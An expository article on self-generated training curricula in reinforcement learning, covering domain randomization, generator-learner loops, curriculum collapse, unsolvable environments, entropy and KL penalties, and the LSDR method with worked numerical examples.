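# Collapse and unsolvable environments in self-generated training curricula

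## Environment distributions that are learned during training

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. What it learns depends heavily on the environments it practises in, which a researcher usually chooses in advance. In a self-generated curriculum, the training system picks or writes the environments itself and revises the choice as training goes on. The curriculum can then shrink to a small set of environments, a failure known as collapse, or fill up with environments in which nobody could succeed. It is hard to prevent both problems at once, because the obvious way to fix a narrow curriculum is to broaden it, and a broad enough curriculum includes impossible environments. Researchers have faced the question of how broad a curriculum can be before these environments spoil the training in work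 ranging from simulated robots in 2019 to language models that write their own exercises in 2026.

### Domain randomization and hand-set ranges

The thing that learns is a *policy*, a rule π(a | s) that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Running the policy for one episode yields rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Their sum is the *return*, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less. Since policy and environment may both behave randomly, training aims at the average over many episodes, the *expected return*:

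J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

That average depends on how the environment responds to each action. For a robot, this response depends on masses, friction, motor delays and similar quantities. Robots are slow and they break, so researchers often train in a simulator, which takes these quantities as inputs called *environment parameters*. Some of their values will always be a little wrong.

A policy can overfit to one simulated body. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained separate policies for a simulated one-legged hopper with a torso mass of 3, 6 or 9, and each policy fell over when the mass differed slightly from the one it was trained on. A policy trained on masses drawn from a bell curve centered on 6 hopped well across the whole tested range. Their method also concentrated training on the worst tenth of the runs, so the spread of masses may not fully explain the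 result.

Training on many random settings in place of one is *domain randomization*. At the start of each episode the simulator draws fresh parameters z from a training distribution q, and the policy maximises its expected return averaged over the draws:

maximise over π: E[ J_z(π) ], with z drawn from q

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to camera images, reasoning that with enough variety in the simulator, a real scene would look like one more variant. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, applied it to physics. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target, and they varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each link of the arm (from a quarter to four times normal) and the height of the table (from 73 to 77 centimetres). On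 the real arm, a simple network trained without randomization failed in all ten trials, while the same network trained with randomization succeeded in about two thirds of twelve trials. A network with memory, which could estimate the physics from what had just happened, succeeded in 89% of 28 trials.

Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, observed that earlier researchers picked the distribution of domain randomization parameters by hand, presumably from domain knowledge and trial and error, and then held it fixed throughout training. For example, *Crossing The Gap* (2020) compared plots of simulated and real trajectories and adjusted the parameter ranges until both varied by about the same amount.

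Training on too narrow a range of environment parameters leaves the policy unprepared for values outside it. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested learners on six simulated control tasks and confirmed that they performed worse with parameters outside the training range than inside it. But wide ranges lengthen training. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, taught a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block, which took about 3 years of simulated experience without randomization and about 100 years with it. In ten trials on the real hand, the policy trained with randomization managed a median of 13 rotations in a row, compared with a median of zero for the policy trained without it.

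Widening the training distribution sometimes brings no benefit. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, trained a simulated arm to open a drawer while varying only the sideways position of the cabinet. With a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the policy opened the drawer. As they raised the standard deviation towards 10 centimetres, the policy still learned to reach for the handle but did not learn to pull the drawer open within the 200 training iterations of each run. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, describe a general trade-off in which too much randomization makes a policy overcautious and too little leaves it unable to generalise.

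Researchers still set parameter ranges manually. *Dex-One2Many* (2026) varies the stiffness and damping of its simulated hands between 0.8 and 1.25 times the original values. *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026) draws object masses between 0.4 and 1.2 kilograms. It also schedules random pushes, with none for the first 2,000 training iterations and then a maximum force that rises to 20 newtons over the next 8,000. This schedule is a curriculum, but it is fixed in advance and doesn't adapt to the learner's progress.

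### The generator and the learner

Vuong and colleagues used a search algorithm to choose the ranges. They trained policies in one simulator and tested them in another, which stood in for the real world, and searched for the mean and variance of each parameter that gave the best score in the second simulator. Over five runs, policies from the optimised distributions scored on average 102% higher than those from the starting distribution for a hopper, and 80% higher for a walker. The result shows that the choice of distribution matters a great deal. It is weaker evidence on whether search beats a careful engineer, because the starting distribution was a reasonable default that no expert had tuned.

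In that experiment, each candidate distribution stayed fixed while a policy trained on it. In a self-generated curriculum, q changes during training because a *generator* determines which environments the *learner* trains on next. The learner's average score on its own training environments is therefore no longer a reliable measure of progress, since it can rise either because the learner improves or because the generator shifts towards easier environments.

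*TeachMyAgent* (Romac, Portelas et al., 2021), a benchmark for comparing generators, includes a simple example of the loop in which a simulated two-legged robot has to cross a track littered with stumps. The generator chooses the height of the stumps and the distance between them, the simulator builds the track, and the robot attempts it for at most 2,000 time steps. The learner updates its policy from the experience, and the generator uses the total reward to choose the next height and spacing. The cycle repeats until the robot has taken 20 million steps. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera et al., 2019) uses a similar loop to vary properties of the robot's body and its contact with the ground, with a penalty to keep the distribution broad.

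The generated environments can also be text. In the coding task of *Survive or Collapse* (2026), the generator is a language model that writes a Python function and an input for it, and the learner has to predict the output. For example, if the function reverses a word and the input is "stone", the correct output is "enots". Running the code gives the true output, which is compared with the prediction. Rewards then update both the generator and the learner, and the generator writes another function. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model does both jobs. R-Zero, the framework that *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) builds on, trains a challenger and a solver in alternation.

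*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines the objective for language models as an expected return averaged over a distribution of tasks, the same formula used for the robot trained with randomization. A question with a single answer is the case where the episode lasts one step. The text of the problem is the parameter that varies between tasks, as stump height is for the walker.

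Stump height is a number between two limits, so a researcher can define a *wide prior* p, a fixed, broad distribution over it (typically uniform), and compare the generator's choices with p. But nobody has an equally natural uniform distribution over all the Python functions worth predicting, let alone over all written problems.

### Mastered, hard and unsolvable environments

Mozifian and colleagues count a task as solvable if some policy exists that brings the environment to one of the desired goal states, so solvability does not depend on the current learner. At any moment, a learner can therefore face three kinds of environment. It has little left to gain from environments it has *mastered*. It fails often or always in environments that are *hard but solvable*, though a better policy would succeed. In *unsolvable* environments, no amount of training will help. Environments pass from hard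 to mastered as the learner improves, and back again if it forgets, but an unsolvable environment stays unsolvable.

A generator that observes only success and failure cannot tell an unsolvable environment from one the learner has not yet solved. Besides the drawer task, Chebotar and colleagues trained a robot to swing a peg on a rope into a hole. When they randomized the sizes widely, a large part of the resulting scenes had no solution, because the peg was too big for the hole or the rope was too short. Wide randomization had failed on the drawer too, even though the robot could learn to handle the distant cabinet positions. When the distribution started narrow and shifted in stages, the robot opened the drawer with the cabinet 15 centimetres from its original place after three rounds, and 22 centimetres away after five. Those positions needed to be introduced gradually, whereas scenes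 with oversized pegs should be discarded.

Checking by brute force which environments are solvable takes a lot of computation. Mozifian and colleagues trained a separate policy at each point on a grid of hopper parameters, which took about 4 billion simulation steps, more than 300 times as many as their own method needed. A failed run also doesn't prove that an environment is unsolvable, because a different training algorithm might have found a solution.

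Unsolvable environments have several origins:

- **Geometry.** A program that places the walls of a maze at random will sometimes seal off the goal. When Romac and colleagues raised the maximum height of the stumps, almost 80% of the tracks became impossible for the walker.
- **The simulator.** Chebotar and colleagues found that very wide ranges could break the physics engine, with the robot's joints driven to their limits.
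- **Meaningless values.** Mozifian and colleagues deliberately chose ranges that included unsolvable cases. They drew the hopper's torso size uniformly from −0.1 to 0.2, so that a third of the draws asked for a body of negative size.
- **Problems with no definite answer.** A function that prints a random number leaves nothing to predict, and a word problem may omit a fact that the answer requires.

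Bounds on each parameter rule out impossible values such as negative masses, which is partly why Tiboni and colleagues use distributions with built-in limits. Bounds don't rule out impossible combinations, such as a peg of ordinary size paired with a smaller hole. For written tasks outside mathematics and code, the line between solvable and unsolvable is itself unclear. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that such tasks are often ambiguous and that no compiler exists to judge their difficulty, so a generator may swing between trivial prompts and ones too hard to teach anything.

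Success on q depends on which environments the generator has chosen, so the learner has to be judged against a fixed standard. *Coverage* is the share of the wide prior p on which the trained learner succeeds. Romac and colleagues measure something close to it. Every 500,000 steps, they run the walker on the same 100 test tracks and count those on which its return exceeds 230, enough to have reached the last part of the course. The maximum possible coverage depends on how much of p is solvable. If 80% of a prior is unsolvable, a perfect learner covers 20% of it, but a poor learner could also cover 20% of an easy prior, so coverage alone can't distinguish the two.

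### Entropy and KL divergence

Coverage describes the learner. The breadth of the training distribution itself needs a separate measure, and the usual one is *entropy*:

H(q) = −Σ q(z) ln q(z)

The sum runs over all environments z and is replaced by an integral when the parameters are continuous. Entropy is zero when the generator always picks the same environment and greatest when it picks all of them equally often.

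*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(z) ln( p(z) / q(z) )

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes the answer. Take just two environments, A and B. The wide prior p gives each a probability of 0.5, while the generator's q has drifted to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Then

KL(p‖q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511

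KL(q‖p) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

The gap widens as the generator abandons B:

| q(A) | q(B) | H(q) | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.056 | 1.614 | 0.637 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.693 |

KL(p‖q) weights B's term by its probability under the prior p, which stays at one half however rarely the generator picks B, while the logarithm in that term grows without limit. It therefore heavily penalizes a training distribution q that leaves out what the prior includes. KL(q‖p) weights the term by B's probability under q, so the term approaches zero as the generator drops B, and the penalty for total collapse is only ln 2, or about 0.693. KL(q‖p) instead severely penalizes placing probability where the prior has little or none. If p ruled out B entirely and q gave it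 1%, KL(q‖p) would be infinite and KL(p‖q) only about 0.01.

When p is uniform over n environments, KL(q‖p) equals ln n − H(q), so penalising the divergence is the same as rewarding the entropy of q. The values in the table match this (0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368).

Published methods differ in the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. Mozifian and colleagues put the wide prior first, to stop the generator from discarding environments. Chebotar and colleagues, and later Tiboni and colleagues, cap the KL divergence between successive versions of the training distribution, with the new version first. This cap most restricts updates that shift probability to environments where the learner has barely trained.

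None of these formulas accounts for whether an environment can be solved. Suppose B is a track with a stump that no walker could climb. Dropping B would then be right, but the prior-first penalty for doing so is infinite.

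## Why rewarding the generator for success or failure goes wrong

A generator that learns needs its own reward, and the learner's score is the obvious choice because training already produces it. A researcher can reward the generator when the learner succeeds, hoping to avoid impossible environments, or when the learner fails, hoping to expose the learner's weaknesses. Either reward, used alone, is highest when the generator keeps producing the same environment, from which the learner usually gains little.

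### Four environments

Take four environments in which a learner's present success rates are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and call them easy, medium, hard (but solvable) and impossible. The wide prior p gives each a probability of 0.25, and the training distribution q starts out equal to p. An episode pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected return in an environment is its success rate s(z). The average over the training distribution is

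J(q) = Σ q(z) s(z) = 0.9 q(easy) + 0.5 q(medium) + 0.1 q(hard) + 0 q(impossible)

which starts at 0.375. While the learner stays the same, J is linear in q. Moving one percentage point of probability from the hard environment to the easy one raises J by 0.008, whether it is the first point moved or the last, so the generator never reaches a stage where further concentration stops paying. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest entry, so J peaks at 0.9, when q(easy) = 1. By the same argument it is lowest at 0, when q(impossible) = 1. Small differences are enough. If the medium environment had a success rate of 0.89, a generator that maximised J would still drop it completely. As Mozifian and colleagues noted, a generator that judges environments by the learner's performance has a trivial solution, which is to concentrate on a few easy ones.

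Real generators get there in steps. Suppose that in each round the generator multiplies every probability by e^s, or by e^−s if its reward is for failure, and then rescales the four so that they sum to 1. With the learner frozen, the distribution moves as follows:

| Reward and round | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
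| Success, round 5 | 0.859 | 0.116 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.83 |
| Success, round 10 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.89 |
| Failure, round 5 | 0.007 | 0.048 | 0.357 | 0.588 | 0.07 |
| Failure, round 10 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.268 | 0.727 | 0.03 |
| Failure, round 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.993 | below 0.001 |

Under the success reward, the average score more than doubles in ten rounds even though the learner has learned nothing. Under the failure reward, the hard environment becomes more likely at first and less likely later, so a researcher who checked at round 5 might think the generator was working as intended.

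If the learner improves, the generator may propose different environments along the way, but it still settles on the same one. If practice raised the learner's success rate in the hard environment, a generator rewarded for failure would switch to another, as its designer intended. But practice can raise the success rate in every solvable environment, while the rate in the impossible one stays at zero, so the generator ends up proposing that one. Under the success reward, practice in the easy environment makes it even easier, which increases the generator's reward for proposing it again.

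Rewarding the generator for the learner's failure also undermines the learner's own objective. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) equate this reward with the maximin rule of decision theory, which judges a choice by its worst outcome. Once the set of environments includes an impossible one, every policy has the same worst outcome, a return of zero, so the rule gives no reason to prefer a capable policy to a useless one.

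A different score can make the generator collapse onto a more useful environment. In *Learning to Generate Levels From Nothing*, Bontrager and Togelius (2020) trained a generator to make dungeon-game levels that the learner would win half the time. The learner received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the generator minimised the square of the expected return, which is zero at even odds. In the four-environment example, the squares are 0.64, 0, 0.64 and 1. Their average is again linear in q, so the best training distribution contains only the medium environment. In their full algorithm, the generator received 90 updates that made its levels more different from each other for every 10 that moved them towards even odds.

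### What makes the drift hard to reverse

By round 10 of the success reward, the generator draws the hard environment about once in 3,000 episodes. Practice in other environments might by then have raised the learner's success rate in the hard one from 0.1 to 0.6, but the generator would have almost no data showing this. Mozifian and colleagues saw a distribution collapse in this way when they updated it only with its own samples. One countermeasure, used in Prioritized Level Replay, is to raise an environment's sampling probability the longer the learner has gone without playing it. *Beyond Discrete Environments* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested that method on simulated robots.

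Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, built a generator that shows how a narrow choice can persist. Two policies take turns controlling the same simulated body. The generator, called Alice, acts for t_A steps and then stops. The learner, called Bob, must either undo what Alice did or repeat it from the same starting point, and takes t_B steps. Alice's reward is

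R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

where γ is here just a scaling factor. Alice has to carry out each task before Bob attempts it, which keeps most impossible tasks out, and the reward favours tasks that are quick for Alice and slow for Bob. For a finite set of states with deterministic moves, Sukhbaatar and colleagues argued that Bob learns the fastest route between any two states, provided that training reaches a point where neither policy could gain by changing alone. The guarantee weakens if the policies can change only in small steps, as they do in practice. It then covers only the tasks that Alice sometimes sets. Since Alice maximises an expected reward, they wrote, Alice looks for "the single hardest thing" and has no interest in the range of things Bob finds hard. When they tried the method on a simulated swimming worm, Alice mostly taught Bob to move in one direction.

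In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Florensa, Held and colleagues isolated the problem by replacing Bob with a simple rule. This Bob could return to a goal from any point within a fixed radius, but no farther. After ten iterations, Alice had settled on one small patch just beyond the radius, although other points around the circle would have given about as much reward. The researchers then enlarged the radius to simulate an improvement in Bob. Bob could now return from Alice's patch faster than Alice could get there, so Alice's reward fell to zero. Alice stayed at the patch because it had no reward to guide it elsewhere.

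Sukhbaatar and colleagues objected that a similar analysis by members of the same group relied on a sudden jump in Bob's ability, which they thought unlikely in practice. But when the group tried the method with a real learner in a maze, the learner failed to reach the goal from more than 40% of the starting points. This may have been partly because Alice's policy drew its movements from a single bell curve, which tends to settle on one direction.

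The generator's reward depends on noisy estimates of the learner's success rates. If the learner solves each of 100 environments exactly half the time and tries each one four times, then on average about six will show four successes and another six will show four failures, purely by chance. A generator rewarded for success will shift towards the environments with four successes. Further attempts there would soon correct the overestimates, but the generator now rarely samples the environments with four failures, so those underestimates can last indefinitely. If the generator is rewarded for failure, the overestimates last instead.

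Rewarding the generator for the gap between two learners' scores, a stand-in for regret, does not remove the problem. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that such a generator often produced simple car-racing tracks that happened to favour one of the two learners. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that the same kind of generator produced much simpler tracks after 2 million training steps. After 5 million, the weaker learner still could not drive plain round tracks that the stronger one found easy, even though both used the same algorithm and trained on the same tracks. Because the gap remained, the generator was still rewarded for tracks that taught the weaker learner nothing.

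**Missing learning signal.** Many reinforcement learning methods, including the one Sukhbaatar and colleagues used, adjust a policy in proportion to the difference between an episode's return and a *baseline*, the return the learner expected. If every attempt at a task ends the same way, the baseline comes to match the return and the difference shrinks to zero. The learner therefore needs a mixture of successes and failures. In a batch of eight attempts, the chance of getting at least one of each is 57% in the easy environment, 99% in the medium one, 57% in the hard one and zero in the impossible one. Once the learner's success rate in the easy environment reaches 0.99, the chance there falls to 8%. According to the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers favour goals of intermediate difficulty because they expect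 short-term progress on them to add up to long-term improvement.

Extra rewards for partial progress may not help the learner. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a four-legged robot to walk to points in a maze. When they drew the points uniformly at random, the robot spent too many attempts on points it could not reach. They then added a penalty at every step for its distance from the target, and the robot learned to stand still to avoid making the penalty worse.

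**Specialisation.** A learner adapts to the environments it trains on and may forget others. Suppose that training only on an easy environment raises the success rate there from 0.9 to 0.99, while the rate in a hard environment falls from 0.1 to 0.02. Under the success reward, the generator's advantage from choosing the easy environment grows from 0.8 to 0.97. Under the failure reward, neglected environments earn the generator more as they become harder, but no environment can earn more than an impossible one.

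The learner can specialise even when nobody has narrowed the training distribution. In the maze experiments of *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, some policies trained from uniformly random starting points learned to reach the goal from only one side. The researchers thought that early batches contained very few successes, probably all from the same side, and that the algorithm then learned to move in that direction from everywhere. To limit forgetting in their four-legged robot, Florensa and colleagues took a third of its training goals from a store of goals from earlier iterations. They added a goal to the store only if it was some distance from those already there, so that the stored goals would not be concentrated in one area.

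### Telling a hard environment from an impossible one

A generator could avoid the worst of these outcomes if it knew which environments were impossible. Suppose it tries each one eight times and discards those with no success. The chance that the learner fails all eight attempts in the hard environment is

(1 − 0.1)⁸ = 0.43

so 43% of the time the hard environment gives exactly the same evidence as the impossible one. If hard and impossible environments are equally common, about 30% of those with eight failures are solvable. The same arithmetic applies at the other end, where the easy environment produces eight successes 43% of the time and looks fully mastered.

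More attempts reduce the chance that the learner fails every time at a hard but solvable environment, but they use up training steps. If the learner succeeds 10% of the time, reducing that chance to 5% takes 29 attempts, and if it succeeds 1% of the time, 299. Episodes for the two-legged walker of Romac and colleagues last up to 2,000 steps, so 29 full-length attempts per track would use up the training budget of 20 million steps on about 345 tracks. Even then, a run of failures would not prove that a track is unsolvable, though a single success would show that it is solvable if the check for success is reliable.

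Florensa and colleagues trained their generator to propose goals that the learner reached between 10% and 90% of the time, but they estimated most success rates from at most four attempts. With four attempts, the lowest rate above zero is 25%, so in effect a goal qualified if it had at least one success and one failure. A goal with a true success rate of 10% would fail this test about two thirds of the time. The method still worked well in their experiments, and a point moving through a maze with several paths learned to reach 98% of it. This is probably because a wrong label did not ban a goal permanently. The labels trained a network that proposed new goals, so correct labels nearby could offset an error at one point.

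Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions*, separated two things that a success rate combines: *validity*, whether a goal is solvable, and *feasibility*, the learner's current chance of achieving it. A separate network, the judge, learned to predict feasibility from the results. It needed only one attempt at each goal because it could draw on results from similar goals. Validity was harder to estimate, so the researchers trained the generator to favour goals that the learner had actually achieved, including those it reached while attempting something else. They acknowledged that this might not cover every valid goal.

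Requiring a success before accepting an environment can also hold back the curriculum. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) builds on minimal criterion coevolution, in which a maze survives only if at least one current learner solves it. This rule keeps out impossible mazes, but it also rejects any maze that a learner could master with a little more training. POET instead accepts an environment if rules of thumb suggest that some learner could get better at it. It can therefore move more directly to harder tasks, but it may accept some that are impossible.

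### Early results, 2017 to 2020

Chang and colleagues write that return-based adversarial methods often create impossible or trivial environments. They cite asymmetric self-play and POET among their examples, but neither fits that description well. In asymmetric self-play, Alice shows that each task is possible by performing it before setting it, and the main problem Sukhbaatar and colleagues reported was a lack of variety. POET screens out environments that are too easy or too hard.

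In the walking experiments of Florensa and colleagues, about 20% of generated goals were suitably difficult throughout training, which was enough for the robot to keep improving. Racanière and colleagues, who developed a rival method, also tested the goal generator, but had to modify the original algorithm to run it on their system. On a simple task of walking to a location, the generator still chose goals of intermediate difficulty. In a harder task, the learner had to bring a particular color or pair of colors into view in a simulated room, sometimes by moving objects together. There the generator tended to choose goals that were too easy. The researchers suggested that most color goals were impossible, so the network that screened goals used most of its capacity to rule those out and had little left for finding difficult but achievable ones.

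Their tests of their own generator produced both failures in the same task. The generator had three training terms, for validity, feasibility and breadth. Without the breadth term, the entropy of its goals was lower early in training and collapsed further later on. With only the breadth term, entropy quickly neared its maximum, but most of the proposed goals were impossible, or at least too hard for the learner at that stage. Removing any one term substantially reduced performance on color pairs. On single colors, where more of the goals were achievable, several smaller combinations of terms were enough.

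Gisslén, Eakins and colleagues found the same tension in two video games in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Procedural Content Generation* (2021). Their generator built a course one segment at a time, adding each new segment only after the learner had reached the previous one. They expected a generator and learner trained against each other to converge on very similar solutions, so they gave the generator a random number between −1 and 1 that changed its reward and therefore the difficulty it was trained to produce.

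Dennis and colleagues tested a generator whose reward was the negative of the learner's average return. It placed the learner, then the goal, then the walls one by one, and it built mazes in which walls cut off the goal. The mazes its learners solved remained about as short as those solved by learners trained on random layouts, and using populations of generators and learners did not help. Dennis and colleagues then tested the learners on mazes designed by a person, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. The learners succeeded in 10% of attempts on one difficult maze and in none on another, while learners trained on random layouts failed every attempt on both. When the generator was rewarded for regret instead, learners succeeded in 40% and 18% of attempts, respectively.

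In their second experiment, the generator applied extra twisting forces to the joints of a simulated one-legged hopper. For the first 300 training iterations, the researchers capped these forces at a fraction of the hopper's own strength, gradually raising that fraction from 0.1 to 1. Then they removed the cap, and the generator was strong enough to make hopping impossible. The hopper's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

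## 2019: a penalty for leaving a wide prior

To drop impossible environments and still keep hard ones, a generator has to adjust to the learner's results without settling on the easiest case. In 2019, Mozifian and colleagues tried to do this with Learning the Sweet-spot Distribution Range (LSDR), which penalises the generator for moving away from the wide prior. They designed it for cases with no data from the real robot, where the learner's returns in simulation are the only guide to which settings are worth practising.

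The researcher first chooses p, a guess at generous ranges for parameters such as torso size or friction. The generator has its own distribution q, controlled by a set of adjustable numbers φ, and the learner trains only on environments drawn from q. LSDR changes φ to increase

E[ J_z(π) ln q(z) ] − α KL(p‖q), with z drawn from p

In the first term, the learner's return in each environment multiplies the logarithm of that environment's probability under q. The term therefore grows as q shifts towards environments where the learner does well. The second term subtracts the divergence from the prior, multiplied by the penalty weight α. Each round of training has four steps:

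1. Draw an environment from q and run the learner in it until the episode ends. Repeat with new environments until there are 4,000 time steps of experience.
2. Draw 10 environments from p, run the current policy once in each, and record the returns.
3. Use those 10 returns to adjust φ ten times.
4. Update the policy on the experience from step 1, using a standard algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

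Mozifian and colleagues ran 3,000 such rounds. Each adjustment in step 3 has the form

φ ← φ + λ [ (1/K) Σ J(zᵢ) ∇ln q(zᵢ) − α ∇KL(p‖q) ]

where K is 10, λ is a small step size, and ∇ stands for the direction of change in φ that increases a quantity fastest.

The episodes in step 2 serve only as measurements. An impossible environment drawn from p takes up simulation time, but the policy never trains on it unless q also produces it. LSDR can therefore keep testing the policy across the whole prior while training it on a smaller part.

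### What the penalty does to the best distribution

Mozifian and colleagues state the objective without solving it, but the solution takes only a few lines. Suppose that the learner is frozen and that q can take any shape. The divergence KL(p‖q) equals Σ p ln p − Σ p ln q, and its first part does not depend on q. Leaving that part out, the objective is

Σ p(z) [ J(z) + α ] ln q(z)

The penalty thus has the same effect as adding a bonus of α to the learner's return in every environment. The probabilities in q must sum to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one environment to another gains nothing, so p(z)[J(z) + α]/q(z) must be the same for every z. This gives

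q(z) = p(z) [ J(z) + α ] / ( E_p[J] + α )

provided that J(z) + α is positive everywhere.

In the four-environment example, the returns are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and each environment has a prior probability of 0.25. With α = 0.5, the weights J + α are 1.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, so the best q is about 0.40, 0.29, 0.17 and 0.14. With α = 0.1, it is about 0.53, 0.32, 0.11 and 0.05. A larger α brings q closer to the prior, and the impossible environment always keeps some probability. Even if the learner completely mastered the other three environments, the impossible one would still get a tenth of the training episodes at α = 0.5.

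The logarithm already prevents some of the concentration. With no penalty, the best q is 0.60, 0.33, 0.07 and 0, whereas a generator that maximised the plain average return would always choose the easy environment. Doubling an environment's probability adds the same amount to ln q whether it starts at 0.01 or 0.4, so a small increase in probability raises ln q much more for a rare environment than for a common one.

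### Standardised returns

The calculation above uses raw returns, which are never negative in this example. Mozifian and colleagues standardised the returns with running averages to give the two terms of the objective similar scales. Standardising normally means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which changes how much protection a given α provides.

The four returns have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.356, so they become 1.47, 0.35, −0.77 and −1.05. Because their mean is now zero, the formula simplifies to

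q(z) = p(z) [ 1 + J̃(z)/α ]

where J̃ is the standardised return. The formula holds only if no environment's return is more than α standard deviations below the mean. Beyond that point, J̃ + α is negative, and the objective keeps rising as q(z) falls towards zero. The KL penalty grows without limit there too, but the first term of the objective grows faster. In the example, every environment keeps some probability only if α exceeds about 1.05.

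The next table gives the distribution that q approaches for several values of α, assuming a frozen learner, exact averages and a generator that stores one score per environment. The generator picks each environment with probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

| α | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0 |
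| 1.1 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

With no penalty, the generator now collapses completely. With α = 0.5, it also drops the hard environment, which the learner could have mastered. An α near 0.9 gives the result a researcher would want, but by a small margin.

The best α also changes as the learner improves. Early on, the learner may succeed occasionally in the easy environment and never in the other three. Those three then have identical returns, so no α can keep the hard environment and drop the impossible one. If the success rate in the hard environment later rises to 0.6, the impossible environment falls 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and any smaller α removes it. This fits what Mozifian and colleagues saw in training, where their distributions began uniform and narrowed as the learner improved, because promising environments became easier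 to tell apart from those where rewards stayed low.

The share of the prior that is solvable, f, also matters. If the learner earns the same return in every solvable environment and zero in the rest, the unsolvable environments disappear when α is below √(f/(1 − f)). That limit is 2 when 80% of the prior is solvable, 0.65 when 30% is, and 0.33 when 10% is. A researcher who widens the prior to be safe, and so includes more unsolvable environments, must weaken the penalty to remove them. But a weaker penalty also gives less protection to hard environments that the learner has not yet solved. The researcher also usually doesn't know f in advance.

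### Why the returns come from the prior

The KL penalty is one safeguard against collapse. The other is to measure returns on environments drawn from p in step 2, so that the generator keeps getting results from environments it has stopped choosing.

In the experiments that varied one parameter at a time, Mozifian and colleagues divided the parameter's range into 100 equal bins. Ten draws from a uniform prior include any particular bin in about one round in ten, whatever probability q gives that bin. If q gives it a probability of 0.001, ten draws from q include it in about one round in a hundred.

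They plotted the distribution of hopper torso sizes from two runs, each missing one safeguard. In one run they removed the KL penalty. In the other they drew the measurement environments from q, which led to the collapse mentioned in the previous section.

Drawing z from p instead of q also changes what the generator maximises. When z comes from q, averaging J(z)∇ln q(z) gives the direction that increases the average return Σ q(z)J(z), which is highest when q is totally concentrated. When z comes from p, the same average gives the direction that increases Σ p(z)J(z) ln q(z), which rewards a broader spread. Mozifian and colleagues describe this as a bias in the gradient that they accept to avoid collapse.

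If the averages were exact, the penalty alone would prevent total collapse, even under the plain average return. For raw returns and α = 0.5, the best q would be about 0.56, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.11. This suggests that the observed collapse came from too few samples, or from a penalty that was weak compared with the differences between standardised returns.

A method can sample from the prior without changing its objective. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (Curtis, Li and colleagues, 2025) also draws measurement environments uniformly to prevent collapse, but it multiplies each return by q(z)/p(z), which restores the average over q. LSDR's update has no such factor, so a return from an environment that q rarely samples counts in full. Under the success reward in the previous section, the probability of the hard environment had fallen to 0.0003 by round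 10. With the factor q/p, its return would count for about a thousandth as much as it does in LSDR. If the learner's success rate there had meanwhile risen from 0.1 to 0.6, the best probability for it under LSDR (with raw returns and α = 0.5) would rise from 0.17 to about 0.28, and the measurements would move q toward that value.

When several parameters varied together, Mozifian and colleagues replaced the bins with a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in several dimensions, and found that they did not need to sample from p. This may be because a Gaussian has only a few adjustable numbers, so results from one region shift the whole curve, whereas each bin can fall to zero on its own.

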